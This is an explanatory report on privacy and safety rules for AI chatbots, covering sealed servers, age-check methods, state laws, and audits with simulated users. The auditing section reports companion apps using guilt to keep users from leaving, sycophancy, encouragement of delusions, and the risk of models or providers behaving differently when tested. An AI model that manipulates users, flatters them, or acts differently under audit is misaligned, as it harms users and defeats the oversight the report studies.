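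Physical attacks can also defeat enclaves. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign Intel's attestations. Someone with such a key could pass off an ordinary, readable server as a sealed one. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company running the data centre has. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks. So the claim that Meta "cannot" read a chat means that it would have to attack its own servers to do so. That is a much stronger assurance than a privacy policy, though weaker than a mathematical guarantee.

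Users also have to trust the app on their phone. Meta writes WhatsApp, which handles each message before encrypting it, so a malicious update could copy the text at that point. A sealed server also doesn't protect a user whose phone is seized while the chat is still on the screen. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed open questions about verification three months after the launch.

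### Which duties can a sealed service meet?

eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when its own maker can't see what users ask. Test accounts still work, because testers can read their own chats. Safety software works too, provided that it runs inside the enclave. A classifier there can examine each message and reply, block a dangerous answer and display a helpline number. But if the service is to remain sealed, no conversation can leave the enclave for anyone else to read.

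| Duty | Can a sealed service comply? |
|---|---|
| Show a crisis notice (California's SB 243) | Yes, the software inside can trigger it |
| Interrupt the chat and offer a crisis service (Canada's Bill C-34) | Yes |
| Report a yearly number of crisis notices | Yes, if the enclave releases only a total |
| Notice warning signs spread over several chats | Not if each chat disappears; possibly if the phone stores encrypted notes |
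| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Only automatically; staff can't check the alert first |
| Have a human take over the conversation (China's 2025 draft) | No |
| Refer a dangerous user to the police, with the messages | No |
| Give a court past conversations | No, none exist |

A sealed service can meet a legal duty that involves only the user, such as the crisis notice in SB 243, but not one that requires someone else to act on what the user wrote. American law on child abuse images doesn't currently create this conflict, because companies must report only the images they learn of, and a sealed service keeps them from learning of any.

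The loss could be serious. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had used a sealed chatbot, software might have refused to discuss the violent scenarios, but OpenAI's staff would have had no flag to debate or account to ban. The copyright plaintiffs could not have obtained twenty million sealed chats. A bereaved family might not find any chats unless the phone had kept a copy.

A legislature could compromise by requiring the enclave to release a conversation when its classifier detects a grave danger. Attestation would at least make this rule visible, because it would be part of the published software. But the requirement would amount to client-side scanning moved to a server, and most of the objections to Apple's plan would apply. Users would have to trust that the list of grave dangers stayed short, and the classifier's false alarms would expose innocent people's conversations, which the provider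 had promised not to read.

### Models on the user's own device

Users can avoid the server by running a model on their own device. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and free programs let anyone run the smaller models on a laptop. Apple also builds a small model into its newer phones. The conversation can stay on the device, so no provider holds a log that could be subpoenaed, and the user doesn't have to trust an enclave.

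Local models are weaker than the ones in large data centres, and many people will prefer the better answers from the data centres. Local models also have weaker safeguards, since a user with some technical skill can remove a classifier or retrain the model to ignore its safety training. A developer can still test a model before releasing it, and an app that packages one for ordinary users can include a crisis notice, so design rules can apply to local models to some extent. A duty to report users can't apply unless the government also requires software on the device that reads what people write and informs someone else. That would extend Apple's abandoned plan from detecting known photographs to reading private writing, and users could evade it by installing a different program.

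## What is the privacy cost of checking age?

Many chatbot rules protect only minors, so a provider needs some idea of who is a minor to apply them, unlike a crisis notice, which it can show to everyone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with companion bot laws and list safeguards for minors among the laws' common themes. A typed message doesn't reliably reveal its author's age, so a provider has to check all its users to find the minors, and on a general-purpose chatbot most of those users will be adults. The provider can protect adults' privacy by skipping the checks and giving everyone the children's version, but adults then lose features.

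Eichen and Leong point out that many state laws avoid this choice by protecting a minor only once the provider knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Adults then give up no privacy, but the provider has a reason not to find out users' ages, and a 13-year-old who types a false birth year gets the adult version. California, New York and Colorado have each tried to fix this.

### The three laws

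California's Adam's Law, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, requires a provider either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to all users. A provider that bans children still has this duty and must also publish a description of how it checks age. The age duty appears to start on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the protections that depend on it.

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, apps get the user's age range from the phone or computer. The operating system must prompt for the user's age when someone sets up an account. A chatbot app must then request a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range.

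This reveals very little, since the provider learns an age bracket and nobody scans a face. But the Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, doesn't require Apple or Google to verify the age the account holder enters. A child who sets up a phone alone can lie, and a shared family tablet may send the parent's bracket while the child is using it.

People who open a chatbot in a web browser may send no age signal. The provider must then have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general proposed regulations on this in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. The proposal accepts facial estimates, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not a typed age. A teenager with a false birth date on their phone could therefore pass as an adult in the app but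 have to show their face on the website.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, New York's law requires a provider to check a user's age by a permitted method before it may offer the unsafe features. This makes the law stricter than similar-sounding rules in other states, even though it defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be under 18.

The conditions in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) apply until the attorney general's regulations are in force. A provider may accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. This wording permits an outside company to inspect a passport and tell the provider only that its owner is an adult, although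 LaCasse describes the rule as a duty to offer a method without government identification.

The provider must delete the information it collected for the check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires keeping it, and may not use it for anything else. The deletion rule works well for a passport photo but less well if the provider estimates age from old conversations, because it collected those to run the chatbot and can argue that the rule doesn't cover them.

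Colorado's law, the *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), was signed on 29 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires providers to estimate the age of account holders and other users by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. Under the state's draft rules of August 2026, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), providers could not make government identification the only method and should delete the data after the minimum time that compliance requires.

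The same draft would also require providers to keep revising their age estimates in light of new signals, including "contextual information derived through conversations". In deciding whether a provider wilfully ignored that a user was a minor, the state would consider whether it failed to act on repeated talk of high school, or on a user who consistently appears as the child in stories about parents and children. A provider can't notice either pattern without examining conversations over time, so a rule about who the user is, applied this way, would require providers to monitor what users say.

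Colorado published interim draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) did not expect the final rules until shortly before January. They may treat conversations differently from the draft.

### What each method collects

Checking an identity document is the most familiar method. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the picture on the document. A genuine document gives an exact birth date, but also a name and often an address, which the provider or its contractor could connect to everything the user has told the chatbot. People without documents can't use this method, and a child may borrow a parent's card if nobody compares the faces.

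Facial estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing a name, sometimes on the user's own device. NIST, the US standards agency, tested six such programs on about 11.5 million government photographs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification* (2024). On visa photographs, the best program's estimates were wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

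An average error of three years makes it hard for facial estimation to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Providers can allow for this by setting a higher threshold, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. If a chatbot required further proof of age from everyone who appears to be under 25, few children would pass on appearance alone, but a large share of adults between 18 and 24 would have to provide that proof. Facial estimation therefore reduces the number of identity documents a provider needs but does not eliminate them.

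Australia commissioned a trial of age checks before it barred under-16s from social media. According to preliminary results that the broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025, face-scanning software placed school students within 18 months of their true age in 85 per cent of cases. The final report concluded that age checks can be private and effective, and that no single method suits every service. It also found that some companies were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's checks. No regulator had asked for these tools, but the companies expected that one might, so they planned to keep data they didn't need.

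| Method | What someone collects | Who holds it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Name, birth date, picture, often a selfie | The provider or its contractor, until deletion | Few with a genuine document; borrowed and forged ones |
| Facial estimate | A selfie | A contractor, or only the user's device | 3.1 years on average for the best program on NIST's visa photographs |
| Device signal | An age typed at set-up | The operating system's maker; the chatbot provider gets a bracket | Depends on whether the person who typed it told the truth |
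| Prediction from behaviour | Habits of use, and possibly topics of conversation | The chatbot provider | Varies with the system and the threshold |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A birth date, when an issuer creates the credential | The issuer and the user's phone; the provider learns only "18 or over" | Almost none in the mathematics; borrowed phones and wrong credentials |

The error rates are not directly comparable. NIST measured how many years an estimate was from the true age, while a legislator mostly needs to know how many children pass as adults and how many adults fail the check. Those two numbers depend on the threshold and on how many users are close to 18.

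### Proving an age without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. California's proposed regulations and Colorado's August draft both accept it. Suppose Maya, who is 34, wants the adult version of a chatbot:

1. An organisation that already knows her birth date, such as a licensing office or a bank, puts it in a digital credential and signs it. Her phone stores the credential with a secret key that never leaves the phone.
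2. The chatbot provider sends the phone a fresh random number. This stops anyone from replaying a recording of an old proof.
3. The phone computes a proof of three statements: that a recognised issuer signed the credential, that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago, and that this phone holds the matching key.
4. The provider checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It learns that all three statements are true, but not Maya's name, her birth date or the credential's serial number.

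A simpler proof, which the cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised, shows how it is possible to prove knowledge of a secret and keep the secret hidden. The phone knows a secret number *x*. Everyone knows *g* and *y* = *g*ˣ, in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work back from *y* to *x*. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends *a* = *g*ʳ. The provider replies with a random challenge *c*. The phone answers with *s* = *r* + *c* × *x*, and the provider checks that

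*g*ˢ = *a* × *y*ᶜ.

The two sides match because *g* raised to *r* + *c* × *x* equals *g*ʳ times (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. An impostor who doesn't know *x* could prepare an answer to one guessed challenge, but has almost no chance of guessing the right one among trillions. The answer *s* doesn't reveal *x*, because the provider doesn't know the random *r* that masks it. A full proof of age hides the signature and the birth date in a similar way, with many more equations.

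The proof doesn't show who is holding the phone, so Maya's son can use hers if he knows the passcode, and a dishonest adult could sell proofs to children. Maya also needs a credential to create the proof, so people without identity papers need another way to prove their age. If she opened her chatbot account with her full name and a credit card, the proof keeps her identity document from the provider but doesn't make her anonymous. It helps most when someone uses a chatbot under a pseudonym and doesn't want their legal name attached to what they wrote.

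### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI chose a method that doesn't require most users to submit proof of age. In September 2025 it announced that software would predict whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, and in January 2026 it began using the system on consumer accounts. The signals it listed included the age of the account, the times of day a user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user had given. Its help pages also mentioned the general topics a user discusses. When the software judges that someone is probably a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as sexual or violent role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult misjudged as a minor can send a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks identities.

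Age prediction may be the least troublesome check for adults whom the software classifies correctly, because they don't have to upload a document and OpenAI already holds the information. But it uses their conversations and habits as evidence about them. A prediction that relies on patterns over time needs continuing observation, whereas a face scan happens once. The prediction also creates new personal data, an estimated age that the user never disclosed and may not know about.

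How much monitoring it takes to estimate a user's age depends on the signals a provider uses. Software can tell how long an account has existed or how many hours it has been used from ordinary records, but it has to read the conversations to identify their topics. A provider could limit the intrusion by leaving topics out, though it would probably make more mistakes. Colorado's August draft would discourage that choice because, under it, ignoring a user's talk of school would count against the provider.

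Topics can also be misleading about a user's age. A teacher who asks for help with ninth-grade worksheets and a mother who describes her daughter's quarrels at school both discuss things typical of a teenager. A 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT mainly to write software may look like an adult.

The prediction can also affect who is told about a conversation. When he announced the plan, Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. An adult misclassified as a minor could therefore lose privacy in a crisis, as well as access to certain content. Altman said OpenAI would treat users as minors when their age was in doubt, and might ask for identification in some cases or countries. He acknowledged that this compromised adults' privacy but called it "a worthy tradeoff".

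The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point also mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. The company can reduce that number by treating more users whose age is uncertain as minors, but this will also put more adults in the children's version.

### What happens to the adults it gets wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million adult users and 100,000 users under 18. Its software wrongly classifies 3 per cent of the adults as minors and 12 per cent of the minors as adults.

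| | Software treats as a minor | Software treats as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 adults | 30,000 | 970,000 |
| 100,000 minors | 88,000 | 12,000 |

The 30,000 adults, who make up about a quarter of everyone in the children's version, must prove their age or accept the restrictions. This is a much smaller share of mistakes than in the search for violent users, because minors are far more common than people planning an attack. But these are the only adults who have to provide a document or a face scan to avoid the restrictions.

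At ChatGPT's size, with 100 million adult users, the same 3 per cent error would force 3 million people to choose. If one in ten sent an identity document, the system would collect 300,000 documents, although the provider had advertised it as an alternative to collecting them.

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, announced that an attacker had gained access to a contractor's customer-support system. The attacker may have seen identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. The exposed records also included names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

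Deleting data after the first check would not have protected these users, because the documents had piled up in the appeals process. New York's duty to delete data after any "attempt" to determine age should cover appeals too. But a contractor could still break the rule, and an inspector would have to check the support inbox as well as the age-checking software.

A provider can lower this risk by letting users appeal without handing over a document, for example through a zero-knowledge proof or a facial age estimate made on the user's device. It can also make the restrictions mild enough that few adults bother to appeal.

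### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, and social networks to keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders away from children. Soon after the rules took effect, the trade association for age-check companies reported about 5 million additional checks a day.

Many people got around the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, where the checks don't apply. Ofcom found that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, and fell to around 900,000 by November. Some users also got past Discord's face scan with images of a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

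Visits to Pornhub from Britain fell by 47 per cent in the first two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Only the children whom the check stopped count as a success for child safety, and the figure also includes adults who didn't want to show a passport to a pornography site, visitors who moved to sites without checks, and people whose VPN made them look foreign.

A teenager in New York could also use a VPN to appear to be outside the state, where its law doesn't apply. The law requires an age-checking method that reasonably guards against circumvention. A provider might therefore collect more information about where its users are, and adults who use a VPN for privacy could face extra checks.

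### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

American courts long treated online age checks as a serious burden on adults' right to read. On 27 June 2025, the US Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that a power to restrict access by age includes the power to ask for proof of age, so the burden on adults was incidental. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny, which asks whether the state could reach its goal with less harm to adults' speech. She distinguished showing an ID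 card to a shop assistant from giving a website information about oneself and one's viewing habits without being sure who will get it next.

The decision helps states that want to keep sexual chatbots from children, because the content is similar. It helps much less with the rest of New York's list. Minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, but they have a right to most other speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A chatbot's opinion of a poem, or its memory of last week's conversation, isn't obscene, even for minors. A court could therefore hold that an age check for these features must pass the stricter test.

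States can make an argument that Texas didn't need in *Paxton*, which is that they are regulating how a product behaves and that a program's output may not be protected speech at all. In the Garcia family's case against Character Technologies, the judge declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. *Paxton* also didn't decide how long a company may keep age-check data, so privacy will depend mostly on statutes such as New York's.

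### The arguments for and against checking

McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports on Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. This doesn't prove that the chatbots caused her death, but it helps explain why parents reject a system in which a false birth date removes every safeguard. Shops check alcohol buyers' ages, and supporters of age checks see no reason to ask less of a company whose product can talk to a child all night.

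Age checks also have support from the industry. OpenAI and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media backed a California ballot measure on chatbots, then halted it in favour of legislation. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, Adam's Law built on that measure's framework, which included age assurance. A large provider that already predicts ages can meet an age-assurance requirement more easily than a new competitor.

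Civil-liberties groups object that age checks change what people are willing to ask. A woman with a violent husband may want advice on leaving him without giving a company her passport, and a promise to delete the image may not reassure her. Immigrants without papers and people who have lost their documents may end up in the children's version because they can't prove their age. A 17-year-old who wants to ask about contraception may worry more about a parent finding out than about the chatbot. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on the EFF's behalf to a federal bill that would set uniform rules for how teenagers may use AI.

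Both sides have a reason to reduce the number of features that depend on age. New York's list combines features that many adults legitimately want, such as memory and personal opinions, with output that promotes suicide or drug abuse. Under this law, a provider that has confirmed a user is an adult may offer all of them, though other laws may still forbid some. Adults also need protection from a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a legislature could ban that for everyone without requiring age checks. It could also require chatbots to tell all users that they are talking to an AI. Age checks would then be necessary only for features that are acceptable for adults but harmful to children, such as sexual role play, and adults who didn't want those features could use the chatbot without being checked.

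## What can tests with simulated users prove?

Investigators can use a test account to pose as a child or a patient, usually for a few conversations at a time. Researchers now test AI models in thousands of conversations with simulated users, who are invented people played by a tester or another AI model. They can do this without reading any customer's chats.

### How an audit works

Suppose an auditor wants to check California's rule against encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

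1. The auditor turns the rule into criteria that different people would apply in the same way. For example, a reply fails if it tells the child to keep a problem from her parents.
2. Experts write personas and scenarios. One persona might be a 14-year-old who has moved to a new town, eats lunch alone and talks to the chatbot every night.
3. A person or an AI model plays the child, using the same app and default settings as a real child would. The conversations have to be long. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found that chatbots' replies to simulated users with psychiatric problems became more concerning as the conversation went on.
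4. Human experts or another AI model, known as the judge, score the replies against the criteria.
5. The auditor reports how many conversations failed and how many there were, for each kind of scenario.

### Tests for self-harm, sexual content and manipulation

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbot models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, with identifying details removed from any that drew on real cases. An AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At key moments the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, so that the teenager accepted an offer of help in one and declined it in another. An AI judge scored the replies on 22 safety criteria.

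The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the criteria that applied. The rate fell to 24.9 per cent when the researchers added an instruction that the user was aged 13 to 17 and needed extra care. With this instruction, failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54 to 15 per cent, but the chatbots still mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk in 52 per cent of cases. They seem to handle direct statements better. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes significant improvement in how chatbots answer messages such as "I want to end it."

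Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so these percentages are not the share of conversations that went wrong. Scenarios with more versions also gave the chatbot more chances to fail.

The campaign group ParentsTogether Action had adults pose as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI. In 50 hours of conversation with 50 of the app's characters, they logged 669 harmful replies, 296 of which involved grooming or sexual exploitation (*Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, 2025). This is strong evidence that the app could produce such replies on accounts registered to minors. The test doesn't give a failure rate, because the group didn't report the total number of replies. The testers also dropped characters that gave perfunctory answers, and held longer conversations with only 26.

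*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but the users were simulated. An AI model chatted briefly with each of six apps and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or similar pressure in 37.4 per cent of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

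A simulated user can't show how such replies affect people, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,161 adult volunteers. The volunteers stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the chatbot said an ordinary goodbye, and 98 seconds after it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. Researchers can audit a product to establish what it says, then run an experiment like this one to measure the effect on people who have agreed to take part.

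### How reliable are the judges?

The two people who coded the farewells agreed almost perfectly, probably because a message like "Please don't leave, I need you!" is easy to recognise as pressure. Experts find it harder to agree on whether a chatbot handled a crisis well.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, most of them with users at some risk of suicide. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the four models the researchers tried as judges caught only 77 to 85 per cent of the cases clinicians put in the most harmful category. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

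Mock and colleagues report that their judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91 per cent of comparisons. Most of these comparisons concerned only whether a criterion applied. In the 58 cases where one did apply, agreement on the score was 0.66 on the same scale.

If qualified clinicians disagree about a reply, a company facing a fine can probably find one who will defend it. Audits therefore give clearer evidence for rules with sharp boundaries, such as a ban on claiming to be human, than for a duty to respond "appropriately". Auditors can have people check every conversation the judge fails and a sample of those it passes. No customer wrote these conversations, so a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't expose anyone's private messages.

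### What a clean result proves

One failure proves that a product can give a forbidden reply, but it is much harder to prove that a product is safe.

By the same arithmetic as for New York's law, if the true failure rate is *q*, the probability that *n* independent tests are all clean is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate *q* that is still plausible after *n* clean tests, an auditor sets the probability of seeing no failures to 5 per cent and solves for *q*. When *n* is large, the answer is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such test runs.

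| Tests, all clean | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in 10 million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5.3 million |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

The table's second row applies to Flourish. Flourish replied to 200 farewells without manipulation, but that doesn't rule out manipulation in one reply out of 70. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about 90 times as many conversations as Mock and colleagues simulated, with no failures.

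The first row fits a test by KORA, which publishes child-safety ratings of AI products. An AI model posed as a child on 11 popular apps, and the apps failed in 47 per cent of the 1,144 conversations (KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*). KORA held only four conversations per app for each of 26 risks, so an app that passed all four on grooming might still fail half the time. KORA also checked settings, policies and parental controls. These generally looked safer than the conversations, a difference that an auditor who inspected only the design would have missed.

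Some questions need far fewer tests. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, held 75 conversations with 25 public chatbots about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians, who didn't know which chatbot wrote each reply, considered 83 per cent of the general assistants' replies appropriate but only 22 per cent of the companion chatbots'. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

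The table assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80 per cent, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean tests is about 0.125 per cent instead of 0.1. The tests must also be independent. Repeating the same conversation 3,000 times mostly shows how the chatbot handles that conversation, and conversations that share a beginning, as in *SAFE-Teen*, provide less evidence than the same number of fully separate ones.

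Whether an AI passes or fails a test with simulated users, the result is weak evidence about conversations unlike those tested. If every simulated teenager writes in English and states plainly that she wants to die, we learn little about how the AI would respond to a boy who hints at it in Spanish. A failure that took 40 carefully chosen messages to provoke may never happen to an ordinary user. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to look for failures and stop once they found one. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

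To estimate how many real users get a bad reply, an auditor also has to know how many real conversations resemble the tests. Suppose a chatbot fails 2 per cent of tests in which a teenager hints at self-harm. If 1 million real conversations a week are like that, about 20,000 go wrong, but if only 1,000 are, about 20 do. The number of such conversations has to come from data on real use, usually from the provider.

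### Simulated users are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 volunteers carried out 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with an AI agent, and 31 AI models played the customer in the same tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely showed frustration. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

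An agreeable simulated user probably makes a chatbot look safer too. When the teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* pushed back against a refusal, failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points without the added instruction. Audits that tell the simulated user to provoke failures make a chatbot look less safe than it is. But the gap that Zhou and colleagues measured may differ in size when people confide in a chatbot, because that is very different from changing a flight.

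There is less evidence about simulated children. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), human reviewers considered 70 per cent of a simulated child's questions clearly typical of ages 7 to 11, and 4 per cent not childlike at all. The rest had minor problems. Clinicians found the teenager in *SAFE-Teen* mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked the messages. Simulated users may also fail to follow their instructions. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of how openly a user spoke about suicide matched the intended level only 36.5 per cent of the time. This matters because a chatbot is most likely to miss a user who only hints at suicidal thoughts.

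Auditors can reduce the gap between simulated and real users by comparing simulated conversations with ones that people volunteer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups the behaviour of both kinds of user into clusters. A cluster with many real users and few simulated ones points to behaviour the tests are missing. This method requires real chats, but a few thousand from consenting adults could improve later tests that use none. Teenagers could help by rating invented conversations instead of sharing their own.

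### Harms that develop over weeks

Most tests start with an empty account and end within an hour. KORA acknowledges that its short conversations can't show an attachment that builds slowly. Memory may also change how a chatbot behaves. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found that models using them were more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user, than models given the earlier chats directly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that real users' accumulated conversations often also made models more sycophantic. Tests on new accounts therefore probably underestimate how much a chatbot flatters someone who has used it for months.

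An auditor can keep test accounts active for several months with memory switched on, though the product may have changed by the time the results are ready. Loading an invented history into the account is faster, but the provider would usually have to make this possible. New York's limits on memory should reduce the problem for children's accounts there, but not for an adult who has spent a year confiding in a companion app.

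### Updates, and versions for developers

Researchers often test a chatbot through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model directly. This is cheaper than typing into the app, but the model can behave differently there. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 conversations with two OpenAI models, in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT.

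Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison on more ordinary tasks in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the APIs and the chatbot interfaces. The API versions were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and changing their settings did not reliably close the gap. *SAFE-Teen* also used APIs, so its failure rates may not match what teenagers get in the apps.

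The same product can also change within weeks. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with another project's results from August. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, such as challenging a delusion or suggesting professional help. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same.

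Companies can dismiss a bad test result as out of date or say they can't reproduce it. When Common Sense Media criticised Meta's chatbot in 2025, Meta replied that the group had tested it before "important updates" (Education Week, 2025). Google said it could not recreate the group's later findings about its AI search (Axios, *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026). Both companies may have been right, since products improve and the same question can get different answers. But nobody outside the company can tell without records of which version gave which reply.

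*When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that companion chatbots should have to show that they handle crises consistently in repeated tests and after major updates. California's audits, due every two years with some exceptions, are much too infrequent for a product that can change completely in two months. Automated tests could run every week and alert a regulator when failures suddenly increase.

### The Volkswagen problem

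In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was in an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The official tests had measured those cars accurately, but only under conditions the software could detect. Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

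A chatbot provider that knows which accounts belong to an auditor could give them a more cautious model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses this kind of deception and notes that it is easier when the provider receives all the auditor's questions at once. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that changing a small number of replies can be enough to pass a fairness audit. Both papers concern what a dishonest provider could do, and neither reports that a chatbot company has done it.

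The product might also behave differently during tests without the company planning it, because AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no example of this detection in their 810 conversations.

Auditors can do what the West Virginia engineers did and test the product under ordinary conditions, using accounts that the provider can't distinguish from customers'. If the product fails in 1 per cent of conversations in the official tests but in 5 per cent of 300 unannounced ones, that is 15 failures where 3 would be expected. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the provider would have to account for it.

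### The access an auditor needs

Unannounced testing is slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in three hours, partly to avoid setting off the providers' defences against automated use. At that pace, 3,000 conversations with 20 user messages each would take 50 days. An official channel without such limits would be much faster, but the provider would know who was using it. An auditor therefore needs both, using the official channel for most of the tests and a smaller set of secret accounts to check that the provider isn't treating those tests differently.

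Test accounts also have to represent users of different ages. Common Sense Media's staff and outside experts hold conversations from accounts set to a specific age, according to its *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter*. Representing a minor is harder when a provider predicts age from behaviour, as OpenAI does, because the software may classify an adult posing as a 14-year-old as an adult. The auditor would then be testing the wrong version of the product without knowing it.

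An auditor needs to see how the provider configured the test account: the age group it assigned, whether memory was on, which safety filters ran and what hidden instructions the model received. The provider should also keep a dated record of every model version and every change to these settings, so that the auditor can match it to the times of the test conversations and identify which version gave a harmful reply. None of this requires a customer's transcript. The settings and the record could reveal trade secrets or help people evade the filters, so the auditor would have to keep them confidential.

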